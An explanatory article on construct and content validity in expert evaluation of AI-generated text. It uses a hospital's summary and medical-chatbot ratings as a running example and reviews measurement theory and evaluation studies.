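# Construct and content validity in human evaluation instruments for AI systems

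## What validity means when experts judge AI outputs

Many texts that AI systems write, such as summaries of patients' records or legal memos, have no answer key, so people ask experts to score their quality. The experts use an *instrument*, which is a set of questions, scales or criteria with instructions and a rule for turning the answers into a score. Validity concerns what these scores mean. *Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading the scores as measures of the quality in question. *Content validity* is the degree to which the instrument's questions are relevant to that quality and cover all of it. Psychologists and educational testers developed both ideas during the twentieth century for tests of people, and researchers who evaluate AI have since borrowed them.

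In a hypothetical example, a hospital is testing an AI system that summarises patients' records. Three doctors read the same five summaries and score each from 1 to 5 for "quality". The first summary gets a 5 from every doctor, the second gets 5, 5 and 4, the next two get a 4 from every doctor, and the last gets 3, 3 and 4. The fifteen scores average 4.2, and the hospital wants to know what it can conclude from that number.

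The hospital cares about a *construct*, a quality that people want to measure but cannot observe directly. The doctors are *raters*, people who score outputs with the instrument, and *domain experts*, people with professional knowledge of the field the outputs belong to. Their instrument has a single *item* (one question, attribute or criterion), which is the word "quality" with five numbers beside it. *Reliability* is the consistency of scores across raters, occasions or items, and it looks good here because no two doctors differ by more than a point on any summary.

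Now suppose that none of the doctors had time to open the records, so they judged the summaries by how they read. The first summary, with its three 5s, leaves out the patient's penicillin allergy. The doctors agree because they are all responding to clear, well-ordered prose. The 4.2 may be a decent measure of readability, but it is close to worthless as a measure of whether a colleague could safely treat the patient from the summary, and no calculation on the fifteen scores would reveal this. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, a critique of using language models to grade text, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) distinguish reliability from validity by the type of error involved. Random error makes repeated scores inconsistent and is a problem of reliability, while systematic error biases the scores and is a problem of validity. Adding thirty doctors who worked in the same way would average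 out the random error but would not reduce the systematic error.

### Construct validity

The term "construct validity" comes from a committee of the American Psychological Association, which set out in 1950 to specify what a test's developers should investigate before publishing it. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) was the first full account of the idea. The committee had distinguished four types of validity. Predictive and concurrent validity depend on a correlation between the test and a *criterion*, an outcome that the investigator accepts as the thing of interest. Content validity depends on sampling items from a defined universe. Construct validity applies when nobody accepts any criterion or universe of items as fully adequate.

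The quality of a summary has no definitive criterion, and the obvious substitute, a senior doctor's opinion, is only another measurement. Cronbach and Meehl made this point about psychiatrists' ratings of "compulsive rigidity". They imagined a psychiatrist who rates an easy-going patient as rigid and, when questioned, explains that the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. That act is no better a sample of rigidity than the test the rating was supposed to check. Chehbouni and colleagues make a similar criticism of AI research, where researchers use human ratings as the standard for automatic grading but often leave the rating criteria undefined.

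Cronbach and Meehl replaced the criterion with theory. A construct gets its meaning from the laws that connect it to other constructs and to observable things, and they called this system of laws a *nomological network*. An investigator validates an interpretation by deriving predictions from the network and checking them. In their example, a test X correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. This suggests that X might measure proneness to anxiety, but it could also measure academic ambition. X also correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and .68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aim. The near-zero correlations matter as much as the high ones because they count against the interpretation of X as ambition.

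A small network for the hospital's scores might contain three predictions. If the scores measure clinical quality, they should fall when someone deletes the allergy from a summary, rise with the share of important diagnoses that an independent reviewer finds in the text, and hardly change when an editor pads the sentences. Scores from the three doctors who never opened the records would fail the first prediction. Cronbach and Meehl gave three possible explanations for such a failure: the test does not measure the construct, the theory is wrong, or the study was badly designed. An investigator who responds by changing the theory has to test the new version on fresh data.

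They doubted that a single coefficient could express construct validity, but they showed how to put bounds on it. The square of a correlation gives the share of variance that two sets of scores have in common. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a supposed creativity test correlates .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least .40² = 16 per cent of the test's reliable variance has nothing to do with creativity. A correlation of .60 with a laboratory problem that does require creativity gives a tentative lower bound of .60² = 36 per cent. The share due to creativity then lies between 36 and 84 per cent. The same calculation applies to raters. If their scores correlate .40 with word count, and length is not part of quality as the hospital defines it, then at least 16 per cent of the variance in those scores is irrelevant.

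That proviso depends on agreement about the construct. Cronbach and Meehl warned that if one user takes aggressiveness to mean overt assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second user that the test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it does not. Two hospitals would disagree in the same way about a test of summary quality if one wanted complete summaries and the other wanted short ones.

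Forty years later, Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argued for abandoning the separate types of validity. Messick had set out this view at length in 1989. It treats evidence about content and evidence about criteria as parts of construct validity, because both bear on what a score means. Cronbach and Meehl had defined a construct as an attribute of people, but Messick's "score" also covers performance ratings and attributes of objects, such as the quality of artistic products. Expert ratings of AI text fit this broader definition. An ordinary test score describes the person who answers, but a doctor's rating of a summary describes the summary, so the doctor's reading habits are part of the measuring instrument.

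Messick divided the unified concept into six aspects, which apply to the hospital's scores roughly like this:

| Aspect | Evidence needed | In the hospital's case |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The items are relevant to the construct and represent all of it | Whether "quality" leads doctors to consider omissions as well as wording |
| Substantive | People really go through the processes that the theory assumes | Whether doctors compare the summary with the record before scoring |
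| Structural | The scoring rule matches the structure of the construct | Whether good prose may make up for a missing allergy |
| Generalizability | The scores hold across tasks, settings, occasions and raters | Whether other doctors, scoring other summaries, would give similar results |
| External | The scores relate to other measures as the theory predicts | Agreement with an independent error count (*convergent* evidence) and little relation to measures of other constructs, such as writing style (*discriminant* evidence) |
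| Consequential | The effects of using the scores, above all harm that flaws in the scores cause | Whether patients come to harm because the hospital bought the system on the strength of the 4.2 |

Messick did not demand every kind of evidence every time. Investigators may leave one out if they can defend the omission.

The 2014 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional bodies publish jointly, similarly defines validity as "the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretations of test scores" for their proposed uses. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) carries this wording over to AI evaluation. The *Standards* list five sources of evidence: test content, the response processes of the people involved, the internal structure of the scores, their relations to other variables, and the consequences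 of testing. A new edition is in preparation, and AERA named the revision committee in 2024 (*Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards*).

### Under-representation and irrelevant variance

A score can misrepresent its construct by measuring too little of it or by measuring something extra. Messick called the first problem *construct under-representation*. For example, a form for rating AI summaries might have items on grammar, layout and the correctness of every stated fact, but none on what the summary leaves out. A rater who applies the form correctly could then give full marks to a summary that omits a patient's allergy.

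The other threat is *construct-irrelevant variance*, in which scores vary with something outside the construct. Suppose lawyers score AI-written memos for legal soundness and give longer memos higher marks whether or not the extra paragraphs contain any law. Messick noted that an irrelevant factor can make high scores either too easy or too hard to get. Length makes them too easy in this example, and formatting would make them too hard if a correct memo lost marks for soundness because it was one unbroken block of text. An instrument can suffer from both threats at once, so adding items to cover a missing part of the construct may also introduce new irrelevant variance.

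Whether a skill or quality is irrelevant depends on how the construct is defined. In Messick's example, skill in communicating mathematics contaminates a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs in a test of "mathematical power", a broader construct. Similarly, the warm tone of an AI reply to a patient should not affect a score for accuracy, but it probably should affect a score for how much the reply helps a frightened patient.

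### Content validity

The committee's 1950s scheme treated content validity as its own type of validity. As Cronbach and Meehl described it, the tester establishes it by deduction, defining a universe of items and sampling from it systematically. A spelling test drawn at random from the year's word list needs no further proof that it covers the list. This reasoning holds as long as everyone accepts that the list defines what the test is meant to measure. For summaries, the universe would be everything that makes a summary better or worse for the clinician who relies on it. A panel of doctors could list these factors and check a draft form against them.

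Messick kept this task but no longer let it establish validity on its own. The hospital's case shows why. A panel could agree unanimously that an item called "accuracy" is relevant, but doctors who do not open the record will still score it from the prose. Scores depend partly on how raters use the form, which the panel does not judge. Content evidence is still hard to replace with anything gathered later. If no item covers omissions, the raters can agree perfectly and their data will not show that the item is missing.

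Not everyone accepts this demotion. Salaudeen and colleagues list content validity beside construct validity as a separate form, and in November 2026 NCME's website carried *Reclaiming Content Validity*, an announcement of a discussion among American testing specialists. Readers of AI evaluations will therefore meet both usages. Under either one, a panel's approval of the items does not show how raters will use them.

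### From a score to a decision

An investigator cannot tell from a list of aspects which evidence to collect first. The measurement theorist Michael Kane proposed that investigators first write out the intended interpretation and use of the scores, with all the assumptions they need, and then gather evidence to judge whether that argument is plausible. *Application of validity theory and methodology to patient-reported outcome measures (PROMs)* describes this approach and credits Kane with a strong influence on the 1999 and 2014 *Standards*.

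The argument usually has four steps, which *Exploring the measurement properties of the osteopathy clinical teaching questionnaire* calls scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and implications. For the hospital, scoring turns a doctor's reading into a number, and it assumes that the doctor applied the scale properly and had the record at hand. Generalisation goes from the fifteen scores to the scores other doctors would give other summaries. Extrapolation goes from scores given in a quiet office to the value of the summaries on a busy ward. The implications step goes from that value to a decision, such as letting the system write summaries without review. The hospital's argument fails at scoring, so a larger sample would waste money because it would strengthen generalisation instead.

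The method is only as good as the written argument. Messick pointed out that Kane, in his own example of a test for placing students in remedial algebra or calculus, worked through seven assumptions but never examined the total score, which can hide weakness in some algebra skills behind strength in others. A total "quality" score can likewise hide the fact that an output left out an allergy. Others find the approach too flexible to be practical, according to *The interpretation-use argument*, a paper on assessment in the health professions that adopts the approach anyway.

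### The causal objection

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, reject much of this. They hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. They consider networks of correlations too weak to establish validity. Borsboom gives the example of a thunderstorm, where the loudness of the thunder rises and falls with the intensity of the lightning, but measuring one does not measure the other. The same problem applies to AI text. Among human authors, careful prose and complete content may well go together, in which case scores that respond only to prose would also correlate well with completeness. That correlation would break down for language models, because they can write fluently about a record they have only half covered.

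If they are right, researchers validating an instrument would focus less on correlations with other measures and more on how the attribute produces the score. This process is easier to test in AI evaluation than in psychology. A psychologist cannot raise a person's intelligence by a known amount, but an AI evaluator can delete one allergy from a summary, leave every other word alone, and see whether the scores drop. Validity would also become a yes-or-no matter, with reliability and bias as separate questions about how well the instrument measures. Many overall scores would no longer count as measurements. If "quality" is the sum of accuracy, completeness and organisation, then these items make up quality, and quality does not cause their scores. Borsboom treats such sums as indexes, like a socioeconomic status score built from salary, education and neighbourhood. People choose the components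 of an index by convention and usefulness.

The objection seems strongest for single items. A summary either contains a wrong dose or doesn't, and it is fair to require that the error cause the accuracy score to fall. It is much more doubtful that "quality" reflects a single attribute, but hospitals will still need overall judgements. The disagreement is also smaller in research practice than in published debate, since Messick thought that directly studying how people arrive at their responses might provide the most illuminating evidence.

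On both views, an instrument cannot be valid in general. For Borsboom and colleagues it must be valid for a named attribute, and the *Standards* require a stated interpretation and use. If the hospital repaired its form, gave the doctors the records, and showed that the accuracy scores respond to errors in cardiology summaries, that evidence might not hold when medical students use the form or when it is applied to letters written for patients. Either change alters the process that produces the scores, so whoever makes it needs a reason to think the old evidence still applies. Salaudeen and colleagues add that a claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what was measured, and that a measurement too weak for a broad claim may still support a narrow one. They argue this for benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) as well as for expert assessments. The hospital's original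 4.2 supports the narrow claim that three doctors, without the records in front of them, found five summaries pleasant to read.

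## Defining the quality to be judged

Three doctors had to put a number beside the word "quality" on the hospital's form, and each had to decide what the word covered. Separate items for accuracy, completeness and safety would help only a little if those words were also left undefined. Before writing items, an instrument's designers need to describe quality in terms of things a rater can find in a text.

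### From a word to a score

*Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024) divides this work into four levels, adapted from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier. The first is the *background concept*, the broad and often contested set of meanings that people attach to a term. The second is the *systematized concept*, one explicit formulation of the background concept. The third is the instrument, and the fourth is the measurements obtained with it. The step from the first level to the second is called *systematization*, and the step from the second to the third is called *operationalization*.

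*Position* (2025) gives the fullest account of their main example, text that demeans social groups. The background concept covers every group and every idea of what demeaning means. An evaluator might first choose some groups, say women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and adopt a definition that mentions threats to people's "sense of security or dignity". Two careful readers could still disagree about what threatens dignity, so the evaluator turns to sociolinguistics and social psychology for patterns that mark demeaning text, such as equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease. The number of times each pattern occurs in an output is an *indicator*. The evaluator also states how to combine the indicators, in this case by adding them. Writing guidelines for raters comes only after these steps.

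A finished definition specifies what to look for, why it counts as a sign of the concept, and how to combine the signs into a score. It also lets outsiders criticise the choices made. A disabled reader can object that the list of signs omits the habit of calling disabled people "inspirational", an omission that would be much harder to spot in a technical scoring procedure. Wallach and colleagues therefore separate conceptual debates, about whether the definition captures what it should, from operational debates, about whether the instrument follows the definition. If the hospital's scores look wrong, it needs to know whether the problem is in the definition or the instrument.

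Wallach and colleagues argue that AI researchers often appear to go straight from the background concept to the instrument. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping, start from high-level definitions and leave crowdworkers to fill in the gaps. One worker may count a factually true generalisation about a group as a stereotype while another does not, so the scores mix two constructs. Wallach and colleagues support their general claim with examples and earlier critiques, but do not count how often researchers skip this step. Literature reviews provide some numbers for human ratings.

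### What health-care studies define

*The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, August 2026) is the most recent review from medicine. It is a scoping review, which maps how researchers work without grading the quality of their studies. Yang, Ko and Woo searched for studies from January 2016 to July 2025 in which people judged language models' answers, and excluded those that mainly aimed to select or tune a model. From 4,347 records they kept 71 studies, 26 on clinical work and 45 on public health, a category that includes answering patients' questions. By "reliability" they mean whether people can trust the answers, not whether scores are consistent.

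The reviewers collected every criterion used in the 71 studies and merged those with similar meanings until six remained: accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity, safety and consistency. Accuracy appears in 56 studies, but safety in only 18. In 47 studies the panel had five or fewer raters, and 22 of those studies had only one or two. The reviewers classed just two studies as using validated instruments, meaning standardised tools such as the Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool. That figure is slightly too low, because they put some studies that paired their own scale with an existing tool in a separate category for combined approaches.

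Only five studies (7 per cent) gave no definitions for their criteria. A more awkward problem is that studies define the same term differently. Yang, Ko and Woo found "usefulness" in several studies and had to count it as relevance, completeness or clarity, depending on how each study explained it. A reply can be useful because it tells a patient what to do next, leaves nothing out or is easy to follow, and it may well do one of these but fail at another. If two chatbots each average 4.1 for usefulness in separate studies, they may have been rated on different qualities, so a reader cannot conclude that they are equally good at any one of them.

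The review also found that some studies had raters score qualities they may be badly placed to judge, such as clinicians rating comprehensibility, empathy or suitability for patients. The reviewers name only four studies with a poor match between raters and criteria, but their tables suggest that the practice is common. Of the 45 public-health studies, 20 scored whether answers were understandable, and 14 of those 20 used only clinicians as raters. A cardiologist who has known for decades what an ejection fraction is cannot easily tell whether a patient would understand the term. The definition of a quality must therefore specify who can observe it.

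*A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues, 2024) was an earlier attempt at a common vocabulary. It reviewed 142 studies and sorted the criteria into 17 dimensions under five principles, whose initials spell QUEST: the quality of the information, the model's understanding of the question, its style of expression, the safety of its answers, and users' trust in it. It adapted most of its definitions from the Merriam-Webster dictionary. Usefulness, for instance, means that a response has practical value and that the user can act on it, which is closest to what the later review classifies as relevance. Harm means that a response leads to negative outcomes, such as spreading misinformation or reinforcing stereotypes.

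Definitions like these narrow a word's meaning but still leave raters to interpret it. A rater who scores "harm" with QUEST has to decide which outcomes matter, for whom, and how likely they must be. The framework is more useful as a checklist of what a team may have forgotten than as a set of definitions. Other ways of dividing the categories are also reasonable. QUEST treats currency (whether information is up to date) as its own dimension, whereas Yang, Ko and Woo put it under accuracy.

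### Evidence from other kinds of text

Researchers in text generation noticed the same confusion before chatbots reached hospitals. For *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020) read 165 papers published in two specialist conference series between 2000 and 2019. The papers contained 478 evaluations of single criteria, of which 279 (58 per cent) gave no definition of the criterion. The researchers found 204 names for criteria, which they reduced to 71 distinct criteria by comparing definitions and the questions put to raters. "Fluency" alone corresponded to 15 different criteria or combinations of criteria, including grammaticality, readability and resemblance to human writing. The figure of 71 is uncertain, because annotators often disagreed about which criterion a paper had assessed. In a test before the last revision of the annotation scheme,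 even the five most consistent annotators reached an agreement of only 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers attributed this partly to how little the papers reported. Four years later, Belz, Mille and colleagues (2024) wrote that names and definitions still differed widely.

The largest recent study, *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (natural language generation), is by Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026). They used language models to extract information from 14,171 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and analysed 3,334 of them. They collected 7,418 distinct names for criteria, though some differ only in capitalisation. They also checked 50 papers by hand to see whether authors stated what their automatic metrics measured. Across 183 mentions of a metric, one annotator found such a statement for 28 per cent and the other for 36 per cent, but both found one for only 21 per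 cent.

The problem extends beyond medicine, but this meta-analysis shows it most directly for automatic metrics. Its evidence on human ratings is weaker because the researchers classified criteria by name without looking at the definitions, so they could not detect a paper in which "fluency" means grammar. Howcroft and colleagues remain the better source on human ratings, even though their data end in 2019.

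The meta-analysis shows that fields define safety differently. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues grouped "safety" and "harmfulness" under the absence of toxic or harmful content. In the health-care review, safety covers the potential for harm, the potential for confusion, and warnings. A courteous reply that recommends twice the correct dose may pass a check for toxic language but should fail a medical safety check.

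### Turning creativity into yes/no tests

The Consensual Assessment Technique, an established method for judging creativity, relies on the collective judgement of experts and gives them no criteria. It assumes that experts can recognise creativity even if they cannot define it. In *Art or Artifice?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023) also relied on experts, but asked them to supply criteria. They took their framework from the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, which score people's responses for fluency (the number of ideas), flexibility (their variety), originality and elaboration (their detail).

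Eight writers, students and teachers of writing each proposed up to five measures for every dimension, first in the abstract and then with a short piece of fiction from *The New Yorker* in front of them. Three of the researchers sorted the resulting 126 measures into 14 groups, with a novelist and a professor of creative writing present at the later meetings. From each group they picked the measure they considered best articulated, based on its word count, and had GPT-4 rephrase it as a question if it wasn't one already. One lecturer had asked whether the writer stops because the piece has reached the moment it was leading to, or only because the writer is tired. This became a test of whether the ending feels "natural and earned, as opposed to arbitrary or abrupt". Raters answer yes or no and write down their reasons, and a story's score is the number of tests it passes.

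Readers can look for an abrupt ending far more easily than they can look for creativity. But the procedure also shaped the construct. The researchers chose four categories in advance for the experts to fill, so an idea of creativity that fitted none of them had no obvious place. The categories also changed meaning. Fluency in Torrance's tests means the number of ideas, but the five fluency tests for stories concern pacing, the balance of scene and summary, literary devices, endings and coherence. The lecturer who asked about endings contributed to ten of the 14 tests and was the only source for two.

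Ten other experts then applied the tests to 48 stories. Their agreement, measured with Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), averaged 0.41 and ranged from 0.27 to 0.66. Agreement on a test did not depend on how many of the original eight experts had proposed it. Kappa was highest, at 0.66, for multiple levels of meaning, which only two had proposed. Six had proposed character development, but kappa for that test was 0.31, which shows that experts can agree that a quality is part of creativity and still disagree about which stories have it.

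Later researchers have changed the construct again. *CreativityPrism* (2025) reuses only the tests on which the experts reached a kappa of at least 0.4 and its model grader (an AI model that scores outputs in place of a person) passed a check. Going by the published figures, at most six of the 14 tests qualify, and those for pacing, character development and world-building are all excluded. This should make the remaining scores more consistent, but it leads to what Messick called construct under-representation. *Measuring Psychological Depth in Language Models* (2024) chose a different construct, readers' psychological reactions to a story, and added non-expert raters. Its conclusion about AI writing differed notably from that of Chakrabarty and colleagues, who found that stories by professional authors passed three to ten times as many tests as stories by 2023 models. The 2024 paper suggests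 that differences in method may explain this. Both findings may be right, since a story can move ordinary readers and still seem full of clichés to a literary agent.

### A worked definition of safe medical advice

Suppose the hospital now wants to test a chatbot for patients, and the first draft of its form has clinicians rate whether each reply is "safe" without defining the word. A woman writes that her calf has been sore and swollen since a long flight and asks whether she has strained it. The chatbot answers that a strain is likely and tells her to rest the leg for a week and take ibuprofen. Two clinicians can apply the form correctly and still disagree about this reply. One checks it for false statements, finds none and gives it a 4. The other knows that a swollen calf after a flight can mean a blood clot, which can kill if it travels to the lungs, and gives it a 1.

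The hospital could start by defining a reply as unsafe if it leaves the reader at greater risk than competent advice on the same message would. It could then split the concept into three parts.

| Part | What it concerns | What counts as evidence | Who can judge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm if followed | What the reply tells the reader to do or to put off | A specific instruction and a plausible route from it to injury. Here, a week's rest delays the test for a clot | Clinicians who treat the condition, with a pharmacist for questions about drugs |
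| Missing warnings | What the reply should mention and does not | The absence of an entry from a list that the hospital fixed before scoring. Here, the reply does not mention emergency help for breathlessness or the danger of ibuprofen with blood thinners | Clinicians write the list, and any trained reader can check a reply against it |
| False reassurance | What the reader believes afterwards | Readers consider the problem less urgent than clinicians do | Lay readers report what they would do next, and clinicians say how urgent the problem is |

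A reply can satisfy one part of the definition and fail another. For example, it might open by calling a patient's swelling nothing to worry about and list every warning sign in its ninth paragraph. It would pass the check for missing warnings, but a patient who stopped reading after the first line would still be falsely reassured. Clinicians alone cannot score whether a reply falsely reassures patients, because their medical knowledge keeps them from being misled.

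The definition also needs boundaries between its parts, so that raters count each fault only once. If the chatbot tells the woman to wait a week, the delay counts as harm if followed. If it says nothing about timing and she concludes that she can wait, the delay counts as false reassurance. Without such a rule, some raters will penalise the same fault twice and others will not. The hospital also has to choose how to combine the parts. An average would let two good results hide a dangerous one, so it makes more sense to call a reply unsafe if any part shows a serious fault, and to report the three parts separately.

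A chatbot that sends everybody to the emergency department would still score well on all three parts of this definition. Yang, Ko and Woo include unnecessary concern in their safety category, and the hospital should either add needless alarm as a fourth part or measure it under another heading. Otherwise its scores will favour the most cautious system. Most published studies have covered less than this definition does. Of the 71 in the review, 12 scored the potential for harm, six scored the potential for confusion, and only one checked whether the reply gave suitable warnings.

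### Shared definitions or local ones

The argument for shared definitions is that they let researchers combine results across studies. Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025), in *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions*, describe three papers that all report fluency. The first barely defines the term, the second uses it to mean grammaticality, and the third uses it to mean grammar together with correct logic, so nobody can safely compare their results. The taxonomy lists 111 criteria with standard names and definitions. To place an evaluation in it, a researcher sets aside the number of raters, the scale and the details of the task, and asks what makes a system better in that evaluation. The answer is the same for a study of flight booking and a study of web search, because in both a better system lets people finish their task sooner.

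Belz and colleagues built this list from criteria already in use, because they think it very hard to justify objectively what people ought to measure. They deleted any proposed criterion for which they found no published example. This protects the taxonomy from their own opinions but limits it to what researchers have already evaluated, so it will omit any danger they have so far ignored. When Yang, Feldhus and colleagues applied the list to recent papers, they had to add six criteria, including empathy, absence of bias and appropriate refusal.

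Local definitions start from the decision the scores have to inform. *TN-Eval* (2025), an evaluation of AI-written notes on psychotherapy sessions, defines completeness as the share of required elements that appear in the right section, because therapists have to satisfy regulators. It defines conciseness as the share of sentences that contribute to a required element, because therapists had complained that AI notes were wordy. Neither definition would be useful for short stories. Yang, Ko and Woo likewise doubt that one standard can serve all of health care. In their review, 27 per cent of clinical studies checked agreement with guidelines, compared with 11 per cent of public-health studies. Understandability was assessed in 44 per cent of public-health studies and 27 per cent of clinical studies.

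Much of this disagreement goes away once a team records both a standard name and its own definition. "Absence of omissions" can be the shared name, and the hospital's definition can add that a missing penicillin allergy counts as an omission but a missing childhood sprain does not. Belz and colleagues expect two well-designed evaluations of the same systems, on the same criterion, task and data, to agree in most cases about which is better. But two evaluations of clarity seem unlikely to agree that often if one asks surgeons and the other asks patients, so the shared name is not enough and the definition has to specify the intended reader.

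If a team has time only to write its own definition or to map its criterion to standard terms, it should write the definition. Other people can translate a well-described criterion into standard terms later, but they can't do this if the report gives only "safety: 4.2". Howcroft and colleagues translated the criteria in two decades of papers, taking 25 to 30 minutes per paper, and had the most trouble where the definition or the question to raters was missing.

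## Writing the items and testing whether they cover the construct

The hospital's definition splits unsafe advice into harm if followed, missing warnings and false reassurance. The designers now need to write items, and then show that the items are relevant and together cover the definition. Most teams have a panel of experts rate each draft item, then combine the ratings into an index. These indices are easy to calculate but give little information about which parts of the definition the items miss, so a team has to look for gaps while it is still collecting items.

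### Where items come from

The literature is the easiest source of material for items. In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) wanted to measure how satisfied users are with an AI system's explanations of how it works. They took seven attributes of explanations from psychological research, including understandability, completeness and usefulness, and wrote nine items based on them.

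Older instruments supply items that other people have already tried. *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2024) took 33 items from four earlier scales, including eight from the satisfaction scale from Hoffman's work. The earlier items mostly concerned single explanations, but Wijekoon and colleagues wanted to evaluate a whole exchange in which the user keeps asking questions. They found too little about interaction in these items, so they wrote seven new ones. They then merged duplicates, which reduced the 40 items to 32.

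Interviews with experts show what people currently need from a text, such as shorter notes in the case of the therapists who found AI notes wordy. But experts mostly remember the faults they have seen. A doctor who has read colleagues' notes for twenty years may never have seen one that reports a test nobody ordered, so may not think to ask for an item about it.

A hospital evaluating a chatbot could find gaps in its draft instrument by collecting the chatbot's replies, having clinicians mark every fault, grouping the faults, and writing an item for any group the draft does not cover. The sample has to be fairly large to catch rare errors. If one reply in a hundred contains a certain kind of error, 50 replies have only a 40 per cent chance of including an example, while 300 replies have a 95 per cent chance.

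Each item should cover only one thing. The item "The reply is accurate and complete" gives raters no clear way to score a reply that is accurate but omits a warning, so two raters may score it differently.

### Reusing an instrument made for leaflets

Many teams skip most of this work and borrow a whole instrument. In health care, a common choice is DISCERN, a 1997 questionnaire for judging written information about treatment choices. Raters score 15 questions from 1 to 5 and then give an overall rating. The first eight questions cover whether a reader can trust the publication, based on its aims, relevance, sources, dates, balance, links to further support and openness about uncertainty. The other seven cover the treatments, including how they work, their benefits and risks, and what happens without treatment.

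An expert panel drew the *DISCERN* criteria from a random sample of texts on heart attacks, endometriosis and chronic fatigue syndrome (Charnock et al., 1999). In the final pilot, 13 members of self-help groups and 15 information providers scored leaflets from 19 self-help organisations. This is good evidence for leaflets, but a chatbot's reply differs from a leaflet in ways that affect several of the DISCERN questions. Question 1 requires the text to begin with a clear statement of what it covers and who might find it useful, which a reply to one person's question rarely does. Questions 4, 5 and 7 concern the sources of the information, their dates, and where to find more help. Chatbots often leave these out unless the user asks for them.

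Researchers have handled the mismatch in incompatible ways. *Assessing the quality and readability of patient education materials on chemotherapy cardiotoxicity* dropped questions 4, 5 and 7 and replaced the overall judgement with the average of the remaining 12. *Evaluation of ChatGPT as a Source of Patient-Oriented Information on Gingival Recession* cut a short version of the questionnaire to five items, keeping sources and dates but dropping quality of life, partly because chatbots seldom mentioned it. Such choices change the results. A reply that scores 1 on questions 4, 5 and 7 and 4 on the other 12 questions averages 3.4 over all 15 but 4.0 without those three.

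DISCERN's *Instructions* require raters to use the whole questionnaire but allow an exception when a question does not suit a publication, such as the question on treatment options when the text is about labour and birth. Missing references seem to be a different case, because question 4 exists to detect them. *Assessing Readability and DISCERN Quality of Osteoporosis Education Materials* defends questions 4 and 5 on these grounds, treating low scores as findings about the chatbots. It adds that the low scores cannot bias a comparison if no model was prompted for references, but that holds only if the systems behave alike. Qin, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative quality, readability, and factual reliability of four publicly accessible chatbot systems*, tested two chatbots that searched the web and two that did not, but left out the source questions, which might have shown a difference.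 It would be better to keep these questions and report them separately.

More seriously, none of DISCERN's questions concerns whether the statements are true. Suppose the chatbot tells the woman with the swollen calf that she has a strain. It explains how rest and ibuprofen work, lists their benefits and side effects, offers physiotherapy as an alternative, and suggests points to discuss with her family. This reply could earn high marks on questions 9, 10, 11, 14 and 15 even though it treats a possible blood clot as a pulled muscle. Invented references could also pass, because the hints for question 4 direct raters to look for a bibliography but not to check that the studies exist.

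Omitting an item on correctness made sense for DISCERN because Charnock and colleagues designed it for patients and information providers, many of whom could not check medical facts. An expert instrument built from DISCERN's questions needs to add such an item to make use of the experts' ability to check those facts.

Some researchers overlook this limit. *Evaluation of large language model-generated medical information on idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* presents the questionnaire as a test of accuracy, and *Large language models and child mortality* says it detects common forms of misinformation. *Evaluation and Comparison of Large Language Model Responses to Frequently Asked Questions*, on knee pain, uses all 16 items but warns that they do not establish factual accuracy.

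Qin and colleagues measured accuracy separately. Three raters scored 432 answers about heart failure with a 12-item version, and their average scores were consistent, with an intraclass correlation (a coefficient that reaches 1 when raters agree perfectly) of 0.87. Two reviewers also checked every answer against clinical guidelines and found 40 that contained at least one false, unsupported or misleading statement. The two measures were somewhat related, since the chatbot with the highest quality scores had the fewest such answers and the one with the lowest scores had the most. But a comparison of four systems is weak evidence that one measure could replace the other, and a system's good average score does not help a patient who receives one of the 40 answers.

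These adaptations all come from medicine, but the same problem can arise in any field when a team reuses a form designed for human writing. Researchers also had to change the PDQI-9, a form for judging doctors' notes, before they could apply it to AI summaries.

### Choosing a panel and running Delphi rounds

Once the team has a draft, it needs people to judge the items. Ghasempour, Sharif-Nia and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of the Rosenberg Self-Esteem Scale among the Iranian adult population*, used six clinical psychologists, two psychiatrists, two psychiatric nurses and two specialists in developing instruments. The hospital might similarly use clinicians who treat the relevant conditions, a pharmacist, an emergency nurse and someone who knows how rating forms fail. The hospital also needs patients to judge the items on false reassurance.

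The panel reviewing an AI instrument may not have the expertise to judge every part of the construct. Wijekoon and colleagues invited 38 specialists in explainable AI, and the 13 who took part came from universities and industry. The researchers' scale measures whether an exchange meets the needs of the person using the system, such as a student choosing courses. Specialists can judge whether an item fits the theory of explanation, but they may not know what would confuse the student. The researchers prepared the panel well, giving it a glossary and three sample exchanges to read before it rated anything. Without samples, panel members tend to judge an item by how sensible it sounds.

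Panel members usually rate how relevant or necessary each item is. Many teams also ask them to rate each item's clarity and suggest rewording. Wijekoon and colleagues rewrote seven items because of this kind of feedback. A team can collect all of this in a single survey or over several rounds.

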